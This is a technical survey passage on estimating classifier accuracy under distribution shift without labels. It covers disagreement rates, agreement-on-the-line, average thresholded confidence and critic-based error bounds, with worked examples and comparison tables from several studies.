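The better method varies by dataset, and on two datasets the ranking reverses as the training set grows. Even when one method is almost certainly better on average, a single experiment may favor the other. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was better on average by 0.015, but a new experiment with one run of each method would show dropout ahead only 72% of the time. It took at least 200 examples to raise that to 80%.

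In a companion study, *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far one run's score typically lies from the average of 50 runs, using six regression datasets and training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples. Scores did not always vary most with the smallest training sets. On Seoul bicycle-hire data, a single MAP network's scores varied most with 100 examples, where a typical run's CRPS differed from the average by 94% and only 6% of runs came within 10% of it. Deep ensembles varied nearly as much there, at 91%. For Monte Carlo dropout, the difference never exceeded 17% on that dataset.

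The likely cause is how these networks learn to predict variance. When a network predicts a large variance for an example, the usual loss gives less weight to errors in its predicted mean, so a poor fit can persist. A modified loss that weakens this effect removed most of the irregularity, whereas longer training and extra restarts helped only partly.

Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks on four binary classification datasets scored by the Brier score, so the most extreme figures probably don't apply to classifiers like GPDA. But none of the datasets in the ranking study had a domain shift, which can add variation. In Shamsi and colleagues' five runs, for example, target accuracies differed by up to 12 points. Kim and colleagues repeated their accuracy experiments on digits five times, but their evidence about uncertainty is a set of histograms for one pair of domains, and they didn't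 measure how much the histograms would change in another run.

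## Can disagreement predict target accuracy without labels?

Unlabelled target data are enough to measure how often classifiers disagree, but not their joint error. Predicting accuracy from disagreement therefore requires an assumption about how often classifiers make the same mistake. Several such assumptions work well on many datasets, at least for classifiers that were not trained on the target data.

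### Training the same network twice

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same images, changing only the random seed. They counted how often the two copies gave different labels to new images. This rate was close to the error rate, though it could have been anywhere from zero, if the copies made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

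| What differs between the two networks | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the training images | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between two networks equals the error rate on average if the networks' votes are calibrated. For example, 70% of networks might vote "car" and 30% "truck" on each image in a two-class group. Two random networks then disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the votes are calibrated, 70% of these images show cars and 30% show trucks. A random network is wrong on 30% of the cars and 70% of the trucks, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The two rates are also equal for every other split of the votes. Under calibration, the probability that both networks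 are wrong is therefore half the disagreement rate, here 0.21. Dong and colleagues derived the same equality between disagreement and error by assuming a correct prior, which is a stronger condition.

If the votes are not calibrated, the gap between error and disagreement is at most the class-aggregated calibration error. This calibration error resembles the ECE but covers the votes for every class, not just the winning one. The bound is loose, since in the table's first row the gap is 1.2 points and the calibration error is 4.4.

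### Calibration fails where it matters most

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality under domain shift, using PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained five pairs of ResNet-50 networks on each domain, starting from ImageNet weights. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations of training and test domain.

| Source and target | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
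|---|---|---|
| Art to photographs | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Cartoons to art | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Art to sketches | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Photographs to art | 33.2 | 26.5 |
| Sketches to photographs | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| Photographs to cartoons | 67.2 | 21.0 |
| Photographs to sketches | 71.8 | 25.0 |

Disagreement was lower than the error in eleven of the twelve combinations, with a median gap of about 6 points. The largest gaps can mislead an operator about which domain is safer. Networks trained on photographs disagreed less on cartoons than on art, but their error on cartoons was twice as high.

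The shared starting weights probably contribute to this. Without pre-training, the networks trained on photographs had 72.9% error and 44.3% disagreement on cartoons. Pre-training barely reduced the error but more than halved the disagreement. On most other combinations, though, pre-training brought the two rates closer together.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The votes have to be calibrated on the target domain, and checking this takes target labels, which would give the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this caveat. Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration carries over from the source, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The target was CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it deteriorated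 as they included images with more disagreement, so the guarantee is weakest when disagreement is high. For a shift from photographs to cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, which is large enough that the guarantee allows any error rate.

Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds for a single network. If its probabilities are calibrated, two labels drawn at random from them will differ as often as a single drawn label is wrong. The equality therefore concerns total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty specifically.

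They did find that the error rose almost linearly as they included images with more disagreement, a pattern that calibration does not explain.

### Fitting a line to agreement

A different straight line gives better estimates. It builds on a discovery by Miller and colleagues, the nearly linear relation between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data that Abe and colleagues used to judge ensembles. The relation holds on many benchmarks, though not all. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that in such cases the agreement between pairs of networks falls on nearly the same line. Finding the accuracy line takes target labels, but finding the agreement line does not. Their method has five steps:

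1. Train several networks on the source data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source examples.
2. For every pair of networks, compute the share of source inputs, and of target inputs, on which the two agree.
3. Convert each share p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability p. This makes the relation straighter.
4. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
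5. If the points lie close to the line, insert each network's source accuracy in place of the source agreement and read off its target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the slope a was 0.870 and the intercept b was −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. Since 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, its predicted target accuracy is Φ(1.19) = 88.3%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

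A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular network agrees with the others on the target. For each pair it sets

mean Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [mean Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

where the means are over the two networks. With three or more networks, least squares then gives an estimate for each. Suppose two networks each have 95% source accuracy, and agree on 94% of source images and 85% of foggy ones. The equation gives them an average target accuracy of about 87%.

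The line fitted well on six of the eight shifts in the main comparison, with an R² of at least 0.97. It fitted poorly on Camelyon17 (tissue slides from new hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from new places), where the R² for agreement was 0.23 and 0.42 respectively. The accuracies did not fall on a line for these two shifts either. An operator can detect a poor fit without labels, which is an advantage over plain disagreement.

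However, a good linear fit for agreement is not always enough to predict accuracy. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that are not neural networks, agreement often fell on a straight line, but a different line from accuracy. Baek and colleagues don't explain why neural networks are different.

The method also requires networks that vary in accuracy. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most datasets. Checkpoints saved during a single training run also worked, with average errors of 2.2 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. Draws from a single GPDA posterior would probably not work because they all have nearly the same source accuracy, so the plotted points would cluster too tightly to determine a slope.

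### Counting confident predictions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only one classifier. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the source error rate. The estimated target error is the share of target examples below the same threshold. If a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 held-out source images, and 80 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 2,300 of 10,000 target images fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 23%. The estimate is correct if the number of target images below the threshold equals the number misclassified, even if they are different images. The version that usually works best uses entropy instead of confidence, after temperature scaling on source data.

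Baek and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true target accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Plain disagreement | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (CIFAR-10 collected again) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (ImageNet collected again) | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
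| CIFAR-10 with fog | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cells from new laboratory batches | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | 7.4 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

ALine-D and ATC are about equally good on most shifts where the line fits, and both beat plain disagreement. In the last two rows, ATC does worse than plain disagreement. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D outperforms earlier methods even there, but on iWildCam, averaging the networks' confidence did slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.5 points.

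Accuracy is even harder to predict when the shifted images show new kinds of object. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, classifiers learned 17 broad categories of living things from some species or breeds and were then tested on others. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.4 points on the new species or breeds and 4.2 points on shifted images of the familiar ones. Estimates from plain disagreement were off by 23.5 and 9.9 points.

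No method can avoid such failures entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable only if the source data and unlabelled target inputs determine p(y | x) on the target, which would also be enough to work out the best possible classifier. Suppose, for example, that half the source patients are ill, that 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy test positive, and that the classifier classifies patients as ill if they test positive and healthy otherwise. Its source error is 20%. At a new hospital, 84% of tests are positive.

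- If the illness has become more common but the test behaves as before, 90% of the new patients are ill and the error is 12%.
- If each test result still implies the same chance of illness as at the source, the error is 23%.

The available data are identical in the two cases, so any single estimate is off by at least 5.5 points in one of them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most work on this problem still makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It studies the harder case where population changes and data-quality faults occur at the same time.

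### Training a rival to disagree

An operator who has to decide whether a classifier is safe to use may prefer a cautious upper limit on its error to a good average estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get one from their critic c, a linear layer on the network's features or class scores that learns to agree with the classifier h on source inputs but not on target inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

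e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + [d_T(h, c) − d_S(h, c)] + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target examples. Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 30% of target images. With 5,000 images from each domain and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.38. The last term, an allowance for sampling error, dominates when data are scarce. One of their target sets had only 68 images, for which the allowance is at least 18 points.

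The bound assumes that the critic's gap, the term in square brackets, is at least as large as the true labels' gap. The reasoning is that the critic was trained to make h fail, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the assumption could fail because the critic is linear and the true labelling may be more complicated. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the evidence for it is how often the bound holds.

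Tests of the limit covered eleven image benchmarks, including VisDA, Office-Home and DomainNet. For networks trained without a domain-adversarial method, the limit held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the class scores, almost exactly the stated 99%. On average, it was 15.0 points from the true error. ATC was closer, at 6.7 points, but its estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases. An unbiased estimate would do so about half the time, so ATC tends to underestimate the error.

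Two later papers change the critic's training. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proposes a training loss that provably finds the largest gap given unlimited data. This loss found a larger gap than earlier losses in almost 80% of the paper's tests, which makes the bound safer but looser. *ODD* tightens the bound by discouraging the critic from disagreeing with h on target inputs that resemble source inputs, where the source labels already show whether h is right.

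### Pretrained and language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the line method to fine-tuned foundation models. It lists Camelyon17 and the question-answering dataset SearchQA as shifts where accuracies do not fall on a line.

With language models, researchers often compare several companies' models directly, without fitting a line. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The rank correlation between the models' agreement and their accuracy was 0.98. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on the symbols of eye charts. Of three reported examples, the most accurate agreed with the majority answer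 97.2% of the time and had a true accuracy of 97.0%, while the least accurate agreed 44.2% of the time and had a true accuracy of 43.0%.

Such correlations show how well an estimator ranks models more than how closely it estimates their accuracy. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), two label-free estimators ranked language models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by 14 and 10 points on average. An operator could use the estimators to choose a model, but not to decide whether it is accurate enough.

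Models can also share a mistake. *NepPlural* (2026) asked language models to assign attitudes, such as being in favour of migration, to Nepali comments. When the models had to choose an attitude for every comment, they agreed with one another but gave attitudes to comments that expressed none. This error showed only when their answers were compared with human labels. Once the models could abstain, they scored between 0.75 and 0.86, compared with 0.75 for a native speaker. Agreement could be similarly misleading on the eye charts, because every symbol on one chart pointed right and the models already tended to answer "right".

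Estimating whether a single answer is correct is a separate problem. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) approaches it by computing how improbable the answer is under a second language model.

### After a classifier has learned to agree

These estimates all treat disagreement or low confidence as a sign of error. Adaptation methods often train a network to remove that disagreement or low confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the effect of such training by reporting separate results for DANN and CDAN, two domain-adversarial methods. In the table, an estimate "holds" if it is at least as high as the true error.

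| Estimate | Holds, other training (%) | Holds, domain-adversarial (%) | Average miss, other training (points) | Average miss, domain-adversarial (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 30.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Critic on class scores | 98.9 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| Critic on all features | 100 | 100 | 28.1 | 19.2 |

When the critic used class scores, the limit failed for one in four adapted cases and about one in ninety of the others. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this from theory. Any critic can serve as a detector of target inputs by labeling an input "target" if it disagrees with h and "source" if it agrees. With equal numbers from each domain, the detector is right with probability (1 + gap)/2. DANN trains the features so that no detector does much better than chance. If the best detector is right 55% of the time, no critic's gap can exceed 10 points, even if the network has given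 photographs of trucks the features of buses. The limit on the error is then at most the source error plus 10 points and the sampling allowance.

The limit from the critic on all features still held in every case, so that critic is the safer choice after adaptation, but a limit that is off by 19 points is often too loose to be useful. *ODD* could have the opposite problem if someone measured the overlap on adapted features, because nearly every target input would seem to resemble the source and the critic would have little room to disagree.

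No published study seems to have tested these estimates on GPDA, but its loss should affect the simpler ones. The loss trains draws from the posterior to agree on target images, so low disagreement would suggest a low error whether or not the predicted labels are right. ATC would also estimate a higher accuracy. In the earlier worked example, training raised the probability of "car" for one photograph from 0.63 to 0.77. With a threshold of 0.7, ATC would count that photograph as an error before training and as correct afterward, even if it shows a truck.

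Adaptation doesn't always spoil these estimates. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy and agreement lay closer to a line after test-time adaptation, even on shifts where the relation had been very weak. The line method depends on how agreement varies between networks, not on its overall level, so it can still work if adaptation raises agreement and accuracy together. Kim, Sun and colleagues propose using the method to choose hyperparameters without target labels. GPDA requires a way to do this for λ, but a larger λ rewards agreement directly, so networks trained with different values of λ might differ in agreement without differing in accuracy.

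A few target labels avoid the problem, because they are useful however the classifier was trained. If the true accuracy is 80%, estimating it from about 15 randomly chosen, labelled target images gives an average error of roughly 8 percentage points, about the same as ATC's after domain-adversarial training. Matching ALine-D's 1.3-point error on satellite images would take about 600 labels.
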